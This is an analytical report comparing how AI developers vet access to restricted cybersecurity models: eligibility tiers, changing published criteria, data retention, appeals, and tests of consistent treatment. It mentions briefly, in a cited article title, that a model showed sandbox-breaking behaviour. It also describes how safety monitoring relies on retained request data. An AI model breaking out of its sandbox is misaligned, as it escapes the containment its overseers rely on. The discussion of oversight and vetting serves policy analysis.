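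*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson described the testers as people and organizations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, but OpenAI declined to name them. A regional power company would fit the spokesperson's description, but it had no application to complete and no way to tell whether OpenAI would consider it.

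OpenAI's safety reason was to watch how the model performed in a small group before giving it to more people. That explains the group's small size and partly explains the preference for infrastructure defenders. But Forlini also reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. A large bank is both important to protect and valuable as a customer, so OpenAI's motives are as hard to separate as Anthropic's were with Glasswing.

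Google's restricted models are smaller and specialize in finding and fixing software flaws. In July, Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and "trusted partners", according to its *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported that Google had not yet published selection criteria.

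In September, Google started the Fairwind Program, which offers a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with looser cyber safeguards than the public version. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three priority groups: governments and national cyber authorities, critical infrastructure operators, and makers of widely used technology platforms. Google already had more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Project Glasswing had in June.

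An organization can see whether it belongs to one of these groups, but belonging doesn't guarantee a place. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. The company promises a response only to "eligible partners who meet our criteria" and doesn't list the criteria. An organization that fails to qualify may never get an answer.

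Google also asks applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, and sends organizations that aren't yet customers to a page on getting started with Google Cloud. A hospital that runs its systems on Amazon's cloud would therefore seem to need a relationship with Google before it could apply. This has a practical reason, since partners use the model through CodeMender, which produces its fixes inside the customer's cloud environment. But being a Google customer is weak evidence that a hospital can be trusted with the model. Google Cloud customers who don't get into Fairwind can still use CodeMender with publicly available models.

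Google doesn't appear to have published criteria for early access to Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model.

### Permission to serve customers

A security firm might want to use a restricted model for its clients as well as for its own systems. This is riskier for the developer, because an attacker who could not pass vetting might become a client of a firm that passed.

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) must apply separately for each service or product they want to offer customers. Anthropic divides these into three types:

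- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer gets finished results that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool the firm has built for defensive work, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access, the lowest CVP tier, and requires data retention.
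- An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, such as an assistant they can prompt themselves. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

For a managed service, the firm must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. For a constrained product, it must explain what the product does, who uses it and how. Both applications also need a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. It doesn't say what would make a service or product unacceptable, but a firm can work out which type it offers before applying.

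The types differ in how much control the customer has over the model, which matches Anthropic's safety reasoning. As a side effect, they favor firms that sell their employees' time over firms that sell software. A consultancy with Red Team Access can apply to use Claude in the penetration tests its staff run for clients, but a start-up that sells an automated penetration-testing product can't apply, because Defense Access doesn't cover that work. The distinction is still defensible, since a human tester might notice that a client doesn't own the system it wants tested.

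In August, before it opened applications, Anthropic was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their security products, and it invited other firms to register their interest. It didn't explain how it had chosen the partners. By 2 December, any organization in the CVP could apply for a managed service or constrained product.

In its June help article, OpenAI initially barred members from "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for customers. Proxying means passing a customer's requests through the member's account, and embedding means building the model into a product. OpenAI also told members to keep any workspace with trusted access separate from systems that served customers.

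OpenAI created an exception that same month when it announced the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on 22 June, according to Millares (2026) in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*. By August, approved partners could use Daybreak Blue or Red in security products, managed services and client work, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains. The partner keeps control of the model and doesn't pass access to the customer.

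A firm applies to the partner program by submitting an interest form. OpenAI gets in touch if the firm's work is "a good fit", and it warns that expressing interest guarantees neither a place nor access to a model. A firm can read what partners do, but "a good fit" is too vague a factor to show what size, record or type of product would get it in.

| | Anthropic, 2 December | OpenAI, late November | Google's Fairwind Program |
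|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members serving customers | Prohibited without separate approval | Prohibited | May not share or sell access to the models |
| Services run by the firm's staff | Open to applications from CVP members | Chosen partners only | No published rule |
| Products with limited outputs | Open to applications, for Defense Access only | Chosen partners only | No published rule |
| Products in which customers prompt the model | Not yet available | No published route | No published route |

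### Do developers choose the winners among security firms?

Axios argued in June that AI companies had become kingmakers in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models.

Suppose two firms bid to test a hospital's software, and both have Daybreak Red, the tier that includes OpenAI's specialized security models. One is also in the partner program, so it can use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber on the hospital's code. The other can use the same model on its own code, but OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes using it to provide security services to others. The second firm could lose the contract even if it has better testers, and it has no published standard to work toward to get the same permission.

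OpenAI presents this advantage as a reason to join, telling firms on its partner page that they can "create differentiated offerings", meaning products their competitors don't have. The 16 partners it named in August include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC. They also include CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which were all launch partners in Project Glasswing. Firms that partner early with one developer may find it easier to partner with the next, though these companies are so large that any developer would probably have approached them.

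"Kingmakers" is still too strong a word for what is publicly known. OpenAI's partners include firms that compete directly with each other, such as Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell firewalls, as well as specialist testing firms such as SpecterOps and NCC Group. A firm that OpenAI passes over can apply to Anthropic for a managed service. In June, Axios left open whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match. No firm is publicly known to have lost business for lack of access.

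The evidence better supports the narrower claim that selective access favors established firms over new ones. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* describes Darktrace, a well-known security company, as one of a "select group of trusted partners". A three-person start-up with a better product would have more trouble getting OpenAI's attention through an interest form and fewer customers to show that its product works.

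The developers also compete with some of the firms they vet. Anthropic's Claude Security, OpenAI's Codex Security and Google's CodeMender scan code for flaws, so a company that sells its own code scanner must ask a competitor for permission to build on that competitor's best model. There is no public evidence that a developer has refused a firm for this reason, but unpublished criteria would make such a refusal hard to detect.

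### Using Mythos through Claude Security

Companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the CVP if they use it through Claude Security, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. This route opened in August with Mythos 5. An administrator turns on Claude Security, and a user selects a code repository. Mythos scans it and returns each flaw with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve.

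If the user opens another Claude product to make the repair, that product runs on whichever models the customer already has access to, so the customer never gets the direct access that Anthropic considers riskiest.

The user's limited control is a good reason for lighter vetting, but it doesn't explain why the product is limited to Enterprise customers. A volunteer who maintains a popular piece of software on an individual plan would have just as little control over Mythos. Anthropic gave no reason in its August announcement. It may have chosen Enterprise customers because the product was still in beta, or because those customers have administrators and negotiated contracts. The company also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it planned to begin with a few large grants to organizations, so an individual maintainer might not benefit for some time.

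The findings themselves also pose some risk. Anthropic says the product scans "code you own" but doesn't explain how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository. If Claude Security scanned that copy, a dishonest customer would get a list of flaws in software other people depend on, and could look elsewhere for help exploiting them. A business contract makes such a customer easier to identify, which gives Anthropic a modest safety reason to start with companies.

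Cloud customers with a committed Anthropic contract still need CVP approval for direct access to Mythos. Their commercial relationship adds a step, because they must then complete another form and accept a private offer before they can use the model.

### Customers who keep zero data retention

Anthropic stores Mythos users' prompts and responses for 30 days by default, but eligible CVP customers who already have zero data retention (ZDR) can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2.

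Existing contracts probably explain the exemption. Some customers may have chosen Claude because of ZDR, and their own promises to clients could depend on it. That is a fair reason to honor the arrangement, but it isn't evidence that these customers are safer. If two banks had identical security teams and clients, but only one had negotiated ZDR before applying, only that bank could use Mythos on confidential code without leaving a copy at Anthropic.

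Help Net Security notes that the safeguards look for patterns across several requests, since one request may seem harmless by itself. Retention supports this monitoring, so exempting existing customers reduces it for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic limits the reduction by allowing the exemption only for internal use. A firm with zero data retention (ZDR) must still accept retention to sell a constrained product.

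Anthropic offers the CVP on Amazon Bedrock only to organizations with a data retention exemption. By default, the CVP requires that people be able to review automatic safety warnings, and Bedrock doesn't support this yet. Oddly, this means that a hospital willing to let Anthropic monitor its use can't join through Bedrock unless it has negotiated an exemption.

Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automatic checks on data stored in the customer's own systems. The private beta includes the investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe. If Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes widely available, a customer's older contract should matter less, because Anthropic could monitor for misuse without keeping the data.

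Organizations approved for OpenAI's Daybreak must request zero data retention (ZDR) separately, but OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't include the eligibility criteria for ZDR.

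## Have the published criteria stayed the same?

The published criteria have changed a lot. Between July and December 2026, Anthropic rewrote the public rules of its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) at least twice. OpenAI renamed and rebuilt the levels of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which is now called Daybreak, but it described the factors behind its decisions in the same words in June and November.

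Changes to the criteria can help or hurt applicants. Some make a rule easier to follow without changing who qualifies. Others widen access by admitting more people or letting members do more. Changes that tighten access demand more or allow less, and their effect depends heavily on notice, since people can prepare for a stricter rule only if they know when it starts.

### The Cyber Verification Program from April to December

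In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the new program, began with a few lines on who could apply. By July, Anthropic had a help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which it later rewrote and gave the program's name. In the table, ZDR means zero data retention.

| | 20 April (introduction to the form) | 17 July | 24 October | 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
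| Tiers | One | One, for Opus and Sonnet models | Three, with Mythos models added | Three |
| Stated evidence | A legitimate use that the safeguards block | A legitimate defensive purpose | Details of the organization, a description of its work, an attestation about security controls | The same, plus documents for each type of Red Team applicant |
| Target for an answer | None | Two business days | Seven business days | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access |
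| ZDR customers | Not eligible | Could join through a separate workspace with retention | Could keep ZDR if they had an exemption for Fable or Mythos models | The same, for internal work only |
| Work for clients | Not covered | Interest form for platforms built on Claude | Applications for managed services, interest form for products | Applications for managed services and constrained products |
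| After a refusal | Not covered | Report or appeal form | Possible reasons, but no remedy | Reapplication after seven days |

Most of these changes widened eligibility. The ZDR rule, for example, loosened in steps. On 1 September, Anthropic promised in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that eligible customers could have ZDR on two Fable models until a new storage system was ready, and the October rules carried that exemption into the CVP. Anthropic later added the words "for internal use". A consultancy with an exemption could have read the October rule as covering its client work too. For that firm, the added words either clarified the rule or tightened it, depending on what Anthropic had meant in October.

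On 30 November, Anthropic widened the program again, opening it to US public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive government work. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), GovCloud was the first region where approved customers could use Mythos on work covered by ITAR, the US export rules for military technology. Two days later, the CVP help page still didn't mention GovCloud.

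The target times changed twice. In early October, Help Net Security reported a target of a few days for Defense Access and a possible wait of a few weeks for Red Team Access. The 24 October page gave a single target of seven business days, which didn't fit either estimate well. The December targets were separate again, and clearer.

The October expansion also tightened the requirements for offensive testing. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September, told a new member that the safeguards would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming or bug bounty work by default. Under the new tiers, penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get and which now involves much more paperwork. Anthropic announced the expansion in August as a loosening and didn't mention that offensive testing would require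 more evidence. The change is defensible, because the new tier covers more capable models and the safeguards block far less. But a small testing firm that applied in December instead of September would have faced a much harder application process.

### From an appeal form to a second application

In July, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It asked affected applicants to check a few common causes and, if they still believed something was wrong, to submit a report or appeal form. The form was gone from the help page by 24 October. In December, Anthropic instead told refused applicants they could reapply after seven days.

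If a reviewer rejects a testing firm after confusing it with a company of a similar name, the firm could point out the mistake in an appeal. If it can only reapply, it has to send the same evidence again and hope for a more careful reading. Anthropic's advice to reapply with stronger evidence doesn't help this firm, because its evidence was already good. The new arrangement works better for a firm that sent an expired certificate, because it can renew the certificate and knows when it can reapply.

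The July form may not have offered much of a review, though. Anthropic said the feedback would help refine the safeguards, but it didn't promise a second reviewer, an explanation or a deadline. Approved members could also use the form when the safeguards still blocked their legitimate work. Those reports seem to have moved to a separate form, which the September approval email directed members to use. There is no public sign of a replacement for refused applicants, although Anthropic may offer one in its refusal emails or application portal.

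The loss of the appeal form is a tightening for applicants refused by mistake, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have given notice of it. The seven-day rule is a clarification, because the July and October pages had no information on when refused applicants could apply again.

### The October list of reasons

The 24 October page had a section on why an organization might not get access. Anthropic listed five considerations:

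- The nature of the work. An organization whose main business falls outside defense may not be eligible.
- Verification. Anthropic must be able to confirm who the organization is and what it does.
- The organization's environment. This covers the laws it operates under, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities to another use, and the risk that someone compels the organization to give access.
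- The final customer. Anthropic takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- The tier. Requirements rise with the level of access.

These are factors rather than criteria, because Anthropic didn't say how much military work is too much or which countries' laws worry it. Applicants could still learn something from them that they couldn't learn from a list of documents. A company whose country's security services can order firms to cooperate could see that its location might count against it, however good its certificates were.

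The list was missing from the help page by 2 December, and it doesn't appear to have moved to another public page. Applicants instead got the detailed evidence rules for Red Team Access. For example, an accredited testing firm that earns most of its income from police forces would have learned in October that its customers were a problem, but not which documents to prepare. By December it could see that its accreditation matched one of the rows, but it had no warning that its customers might matter.

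It is unclear whether Anthropic stopped weighing these factors, which would widen eligibility, or still weighs them without telling applicants, which would leave the standard unchanged but make the public explanation worse. The December rules include a row for government red teams, and the GovCloud offer covers work on military technology, so Anthropic accepts some defense-related users. But it also accepted some before October. According to Anthropic, Booz Allen, a contractor with extensive US defense and intelligence work, took part in Project Glasswing. The October factor was therefore probably never a ban, and American examples are little help to a foreign firm wondering about its own government's powers.

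The new evidence rules are hard to classify for a similar reason. Publishing the list clarified an existing requirement if reviewers were already asking for certificates and test reports in October, but it tightened the criteria without notice if they began asking in November.

Anthropic also changed its wording on removing members. In the September email, it reserved the right to narrow or revoke access if a member's activity fell outside the approved uses. In October, it wrote on the page that it might "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" and gave no conditions. By December, it had tied removal to activity that violates its policies, while keeping the decision in its "sole discretion". The December text is better for members than the October one because they can at least tell what sort of conduct puts their access at risk.

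### Notice and the treatment of existing members

The stricter login rules for Defense Access are the best example of criteria being tightened with notice. On 24 October, Anthropic gave members until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, with looser temporary rules until then. A regional hospital with no suitable equipment had more than seven weeks to buy security keys and train its staff, and the temporary rules reduced the risk during that time.

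For the period after the deadline, the December page bars "static or long-lived API keys" in one place and all API keys in another. A team that planned to use keys lasting one hour wouldn't know whether it had to rebuild its tools.

In October, Anthropic let members of Glasswing and the earlier CVP keep their existing terms, including the old security requirements. For the newer models, it would move members to "the relevant new program tier" without requiring a new application.

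The firm approved in September can therefore keep doing basic penetration testing on the older Claude models. What it can do with Opus 5.5 depends on which tier Anthropic considers relevant, and the October page specified the tier only for Glasswing members. If the firm were placed in Defense Access, it would have to choose between an older model that helps with penetration tests and a newer one that often blocks them. Protecting access to particular models is useful, but less so as newer models surpass them.

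The section for existing members was also gone by 2 December. Removing a paragraph from a help page doesn't normally cancel an agreement, so their terms presumably still hold, but members can no longer cite the public text.

### Trusted Access for Cyber since February

TAC began in February with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI let members seek higher tiers by doing more to prove they were genuine defenders, according to PYMNTS. The clearest evidence of later changes comes from comparing the 3 June and 30 November versions of OpenAI's main help page.

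| | 3 June | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | GPT‑5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT‑5.5 with trusted access, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Standard, Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red, and a separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Can apply, with no stated minimum age or highest level | Must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue |
| Factors in the decision | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, ability to strengthen wider security | The same, in the same words |
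| Companies whose products run on OpenAI's API | Need a separate organization or workspace for security work | Can use one organization if they turn Daybreak on only for internal projects and users |
| Use of trusted access for customers | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a pointer to the partner program |
| Target for an answer | None | None |

The rule for companies with their own products has widened, so they don't need to set up a second organization. The rule for individuals appears to have become stricter. OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception, which may mean that it let earlier members keep their access, but it doesn't explain when or why it closed the higher level to new individuals.

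The decision factors are the most stable text in either company's program, but also among the vaguest. OpenAI could have become much stricter about "risk considerations" between June and November without changing the text. Stable criteria help applicants only when they are specific enough to constrain the developer.

Blue has also become less useful without any change to who can join, because approval alone no longer reduces refusals on OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in October that every CVP tier would include "new models moving forward".

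OpenAI has given notice of some restrictions. It published the date GPT‑5.5‑Cyber will leave its API at least nine weeks ahead, though it doesn't promise current users a place on a newer cyber model. In late October it emailed individual Blue members, giving them about three weeks' notice that their API access would end and about four weeks' notice that it planned to start training on their sessions. Infobae reports that OpenAI updated its public help page on data controls on 30 October without giving a start date for the training or a way for Daybreak members to opt out. People about to apply hadn't received the email, so they could have joined that week without knowing about these changes.

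OpenAI came closest to tightening its criteria without notice in August, when it removed some individuals' Blue access after a technical error and made them reapply under its current requirements. Any requirement added since they joined took effect immediately for them.

OpenAI also made access cheaper for some groups. In September it committed $1 billion in credits for its own products to defenders such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source projects, starting in the United States. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), about 2,000 organizations and workspaces already had approval. The credits widen access for a utility only if it can pass the review but couldn't otherwise pay for the model.

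### Why the rules change so quickly

The simplest explanation is that the models changed. In July the CVP covered only Opus and Sonnet models, for which a short application with a two-day target may have been reasonable. In October it began giving approved testing firms Mythos models with few of the usual blocks. This made a mistaken approval more dangerous and gave Anthropic reason to ask for more than a legitimate purpose.

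Better safeguards can allow wider access. In June, when Anthropic still lacked the safeguards for a general release of Mythos-class models, it said only that it intended to scale up the CVP. By August, it said that its work on safeguards was letting it expand access. New kinds of attack can also lead to changes in the criteria. In September, Anthropic described cases of misuse in which someone had stolen or misappropriated business customers' login credentials. These cases help explain the stricter login rules that followed a few weeks later.

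Greater model capability doesn't explain every change. It is a reason to demand better evidence from a testing firm, but not to stop telling applicants that military customers count against them. If anything, it makes an appeal more valuable, because a wrongly refused defender misses out on more. High demand, a rewrite by a different team or legal advice could account for these changes, but Anthropic hasn't given a reason for either.

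### What a change log would add

Neither company's help page has a public history of its rules. Anthropic's December page is labelled "Updated October 6, 2026", although its text differs greatly from the 24 October copy. OpenAI's page shows only the time since its last edit, such as "36 minutes ago". The metadata of Anthropic's 6 October announcement records an edit the next morning, which may have only corrected a typo, but the date on the page stayed the same.

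A change log would list each change with its date, the old and new wording, the people it affects and the day it takes effect. An entry for the October list might read, "2 December: removed the list of reasons for ineligibility. We still consider all five." The police contractor now has to guess whether it is worth applying, but it would know that it was if the second sentence were instead "We no longer consider an organization's customers."

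A log would also help people whose applications were pending when the criteria changed. Someone who applied on 20 November and was refused on 4 December could see which evidence rules were public on each date, and whether the refusal might rest on a missing document that they hadn't been asked for. Anthropic already offers a small part of this by letting applicants download a PDF of their application and the terms they accepted. The PDF doesn't include that day's help page, so a careful applicant would save a copy of that too.

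## Are the criteria applied consistently?

Without figures on refusals, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI applies its access rules consistently. The available evidence consists of admissions of error, announcements from successful applicants and complaints from unsuccessful ones. It is good evidence that mistakes happen, but it doesn't show whether they affect some kinds of applicant more than others.

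### What consistency means

A developer applies its criteria consistently if applicants who match on every criterion get the same result. For example, if two small testing firms both have the registration, certified testers and client reference that Anthropic asks for, but Anthropic approves only one, the criteria don't explain why it refused the other.

A developer can apply a bad rule consistently. For example, it could publish a rule excluding firms with fewer than 50 employees and refuse every such firm.

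Inconsistency can be random or systematic. A hurried reviewer might overlook any applicant's certificate, and an applicant rejected for that reason has a fair chance if it applies again. If reviewers trust the developer's existing customers more than new applicants with the same documents, a new applicant can reapply many times and face the same disadvantage each time.

OpenAI has publicly endorsed even treatment. In April, one of its cyber researchers told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But it is hard to check whether OpenAI treats organizations evenly, because its application form sets almost no conditions and the decision depends on factors such as "risk considerations". Any two organizations differ in risk somehow, so OpenAI could almost always justify accepting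 one and rejecting the other. Consistency is easier to test where the criteria are specific, as they are for Anthropic's Red Team Access and for individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue.

### The missing numbers

To check whether the criteria are applied consistently, an outsider would need the number of applications, the number of refusals and the reasons for them, broken down by type of applicant. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any of these for its Cyber Verification Program. The closest it has come is a prediction, reported by Help Net Security, that many companies doing defensive work would qualify for Defense Access. OpenAI's Daybreak help pages don't include the numbers either, and neither company's pages mention an outside audit of its decisions.

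By September, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had Daybreak approval, but that count isn't enough to tell whether the criteria were applied consistently. It could be 80% of 2,500 applicants or 10% of 20,000. Even an overall approval rate could hide unequal treatment, since a rate of 70% could mean 70% for large and small firms alike, or 80% for large firms and 60% for an equal number of small ones.

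Refusal rates can differ between groups even when a developer applies its criteria consistently, so the reasons for refusals matter. If small firms send expired certificates more often than large firms, a developer that refuses every applicant with an expired certificate will refuse a larger share of small firms.

The strongest public evidence of inconsistency in the CVP is Anthropic's admission in July that it expected to "occasionally" refuse eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors, but the admission was a prediction and gave no error rate. "Occasionally" could mean wrongly refusing 2% of all eligible applicants, or 10% of eligible small firms and no large ones.

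### Why announcements of acceptance can't reveal unequal treatment

Several security companies have announced that they joined the CVP. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how one of them plans to use Claude, for example to study how an attacker could combine several flaws. The article doesn't explain which facts about ArmorCode persuaded Anthropic. The company may not know, because the approval email that Anthropic sent another member in September refers to "the details of your submission" without identifying which details mattered.

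Firms also choose whether to announce their participation, and marketing influences that choice. Elisity, which sells software that divides networks into small zones to contain intruders, called itself the first vendor in its field to announce. The sources listed in an AppSec Santa newsletter (2026) include a May announcement from IRONSCALES as the first verified email security vendor and a similar headline from the data security company MIND. The second email security vendor admitted has less to gain from an announcement, so the public is less likely to hear of it.

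*Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the most systematic attempt to survey the program's members. Secure.com, a security vendor and itself a member, searched for companies that had announced their acceptance and sorted them by field, intended use, benefit to customers and safeguards. The companies fell into seven fields, but most worked in application security or exposure management (working out which weaknesses an attacker could reach). Secure.com acknowledges that this concentration may reflect which companies chose to announce, because Anthropic publishes no list of members.

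Even a complete list of members would leave out the refused applicants. The number of announcements from any group depends on how many firms applied, what share Anthropic approved, and what share of those went public. Suppose 20 start-ups announce that they have joined. Anthropic could have approved 20 of 25 applicants, all of which went public, or 40 of 200, half of which did. The approval rate would be 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

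### What the documented refusals show

Complaints from refused applicants are more useful because some allow a comparison with applicants who were approved. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher whom OpenAI refused after a successful identity check says a colleague on the same team was approved after a few tries on different devices. They had the same employer and presumably did similar work, so the different results look inconsistent.

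But the researcher also suspects that an accidental earlier application through the organization route caused the problem. If so, the difference between the two colleagues had nothing to do with their trustworthiness and isn't mentioned in the published conditions. OpenAI's support staff wouldn't explain the result and said the program didn't allow retries, although the researcher's screen showed a prompt to try again.

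The same researcher had passed Anthropic's verification immediately. That isn't evidence of inconsistency by either company, since each applies its own rules.

In August, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and asked them to verify again. This comes closer to a controlled comparison because the same person applied twice. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports being approved on 11 August and losing that approval on 19 August without changing their account or subscription. Other users report failing the new check. One failed three times and then couldn't start the process again. After another failed, OpenAI's system still marked their account and plan as eligible.

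There are at least three possible explanations:

- OpenAI had approved some of these people by mistake, and the later refusals were correct.
- OpenAI's requirements had changed. This seems less likely for people whose approval was only days old, although Daybreak Blue itself was new that month.
- The new check was faulty. One user claimed that it recorded a failure even when the applicant passed the identity check.

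Under the first and third explanations, OpenAI gave the same person two different answers under the same rules, and one was wrong, though OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle which. The thread also doesn't show how common the problem was, because people who passed the second check had little reason to post. OpenAI described the affected group as a "limited set of users".

These cases mainly suggest that an automated process made errors and that the people affected had difficulty getting them corrected. None suggests that OpenAI favored one type of applicant over another.

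### The exemption for Glasswing members

Two differences in treatment are public, so each can be checked for a stated reason. In the first, members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access, the top CVP tier, without reapproval for the models they already used. CNA reported that new applicants go through a review that Anthropic conducts with the US government.

Anthropic published this exemption in October and offered it to Glasswing members as a group. The exemption is therefore consistent in the narrow sense, because the rules mentioned membership. But Anthropic gave no reason for it on the October page.

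The most likely reason is earlier vetting. The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that members had already met Anthropic's security requirements. Checking the same controls again might therefore achieve little. But Anthropic had chosen many members because many people depended on their code, which doesn't show that they meet the tier's other conditions.

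Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid interrupting members who were repairing flaws. This is a good reason to let them keep their older models on existing terms, which Anthropic did, but it doesn't explain why they also got newer models in the least restricted tier.

Two companies that differ only in when and how Anthropic admitted them can get different access. Suppose both make hospital software, scan only their own code and have identical security controls. One joined Glasswing in June, and the other applied to the CVP in November. The first has a place in the top tier, while Anthropic's guidance would direct the second to Defense Access.

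OpenAI required individuals who already had Daybreak access to meet its new account security rules by 1 October or lose access, so old and new members faced the same condition. This is more even-handed than exempting existing members, but harder on people who joined under looser rules.

### Faster and slower reviews

Anthropic also takes longer to review applications for the higher tiers. This isn't inconsistent, since those applicants are asking for different capabilities.

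Anthropic attributes the wait for Specialized Access to its in-depth review with the government. It says Red Team reviews miss their two-week target because of high demand, but it doesn't explain why the target is two weeks. Two obvious reasons are the extra documents and the greater harm an attacker could do in that tier. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which makes the difference in wait times easier to justify.

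Comparing similar applicants in the same tier would be more revealing. Anthropic says reviews go faster when applicants link to a source it can check independently. A large company can link to its annual report, while a three-person testing firm may have to upload a redacted client contract. If the small firm waits longer, Anthropic's published advice could explain the delay.

High demand is a weaker explanation for differences of this kind. A backlog makes everyone wait, but Anthropic doesn't publish the order in which it reviews applications. There is no sign that it reviews its biggest customers first, but if it did, "high demand" would still be a true explanation for the delay. Applicants couldn't tell whether this was happening, because if a review overruns, Anthropic only tells them not to reapply or contact support.

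### How many applications a test would need

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Anthropic is more likely to approve testing firms that were already large customers. Suppose also that every firm in the study meets all the conditions in the same row of Anthropic's evidence rules, and that the true approval rates are 80% for the large customers and 60% for the others.

A small study would probably miss this gap. With ten firms in each group, the investigator might see eight approvals in one and six in the other. But if Anthropic had approved 14 of the 20 firms without regard to group, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 63% of the time.

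A better study starts by choosing how much error to accept. Testing at the 5% level means that if the true rates were equal, the investigator would wrongly report a gap about 5% of the time. The investigator also wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula for comparing two rates then gives the number of applications, n, needed in each group:

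n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.60)²

n = (1.270 + 0.531)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 81.1

Rounding up gives 82 applications in each group, or 164 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, allowing for a gap in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The 0.70 is the average of the two approval rates, and the 0.30 is the average refusal rate. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, first if the groups had the same approval rate and then if the rates were 80% and 60%. With 82 applications per group, chance would typically move the observed gap by about 7 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a true gap of 20 points.

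The required number grows quickly as the gap shrinks:

| True approval rates | Applications needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 |

The calculation assumes that the firms apply independently and that the investigator learns every result. The investigator must also choose the comparison in advance. Someone who tried 20 comparisons at the 5% level would expect about one false positive even if Anthropic treated everyone alike.

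A gap wouldn't prove favoritism, because reviewers might be using an unpublished criterion. For example, Anthropic no longer lists military customers as a factor, but if reviewers still counted them against an applicant and more of the refused firms worked for armed forces, that could produce the gap. The study would then have found that the published criteria were incomplete, which applicants would also want to know.

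### Who could run the test

Researchers who study discrimination in hiring sometimes send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name. This method works badly for trusted access because an invented testing firm would need a business registration, certified staff and a client reference. The researchers would have to forge documents or deceive the bodies that issue them, and would also break the rule that applications must be accurate.

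The results would also be hard to interpret, because a developer should refuse a fake firm. A developer that refused more of the invented start-ups than the invented large companies might only have been better at spotting fake start-ups. Sending 164 fake applications would also lengthen the queue for real defenders.

Pooling real applicants' records avoids these problems. An independent group could ask firms to share their applications and the results in confidence. The group should recruit firms before they apply and follow all of them to a decision. If it recruited them after the decisions, firms angry about a refusal might be more likely to join than firms that were accepted. Even then, the group would rarely learn why the developer refused a firm.

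An auditor with access to the developer's files could see the reasons for decisions and the applications that nobody volunteered. The auditor could also give a second reviewer a sample of applications with the names removed. If the two reviewers often disagreed about the same application, the process would be unreliable even if no group did worse than another. Giving a third reviewer the same applications with the names restored could help show whether a famous name affects the decision.

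This approach would also work for Specialized Access, which may never have 82 comparable applicants in each group. The auditor could read every file and check whether each refusal is based on a published condition. The developer would have to let the auditor choose the files, because it could otherwise supply only its most careful decisions.

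## Can criteria be published without helping attackers?

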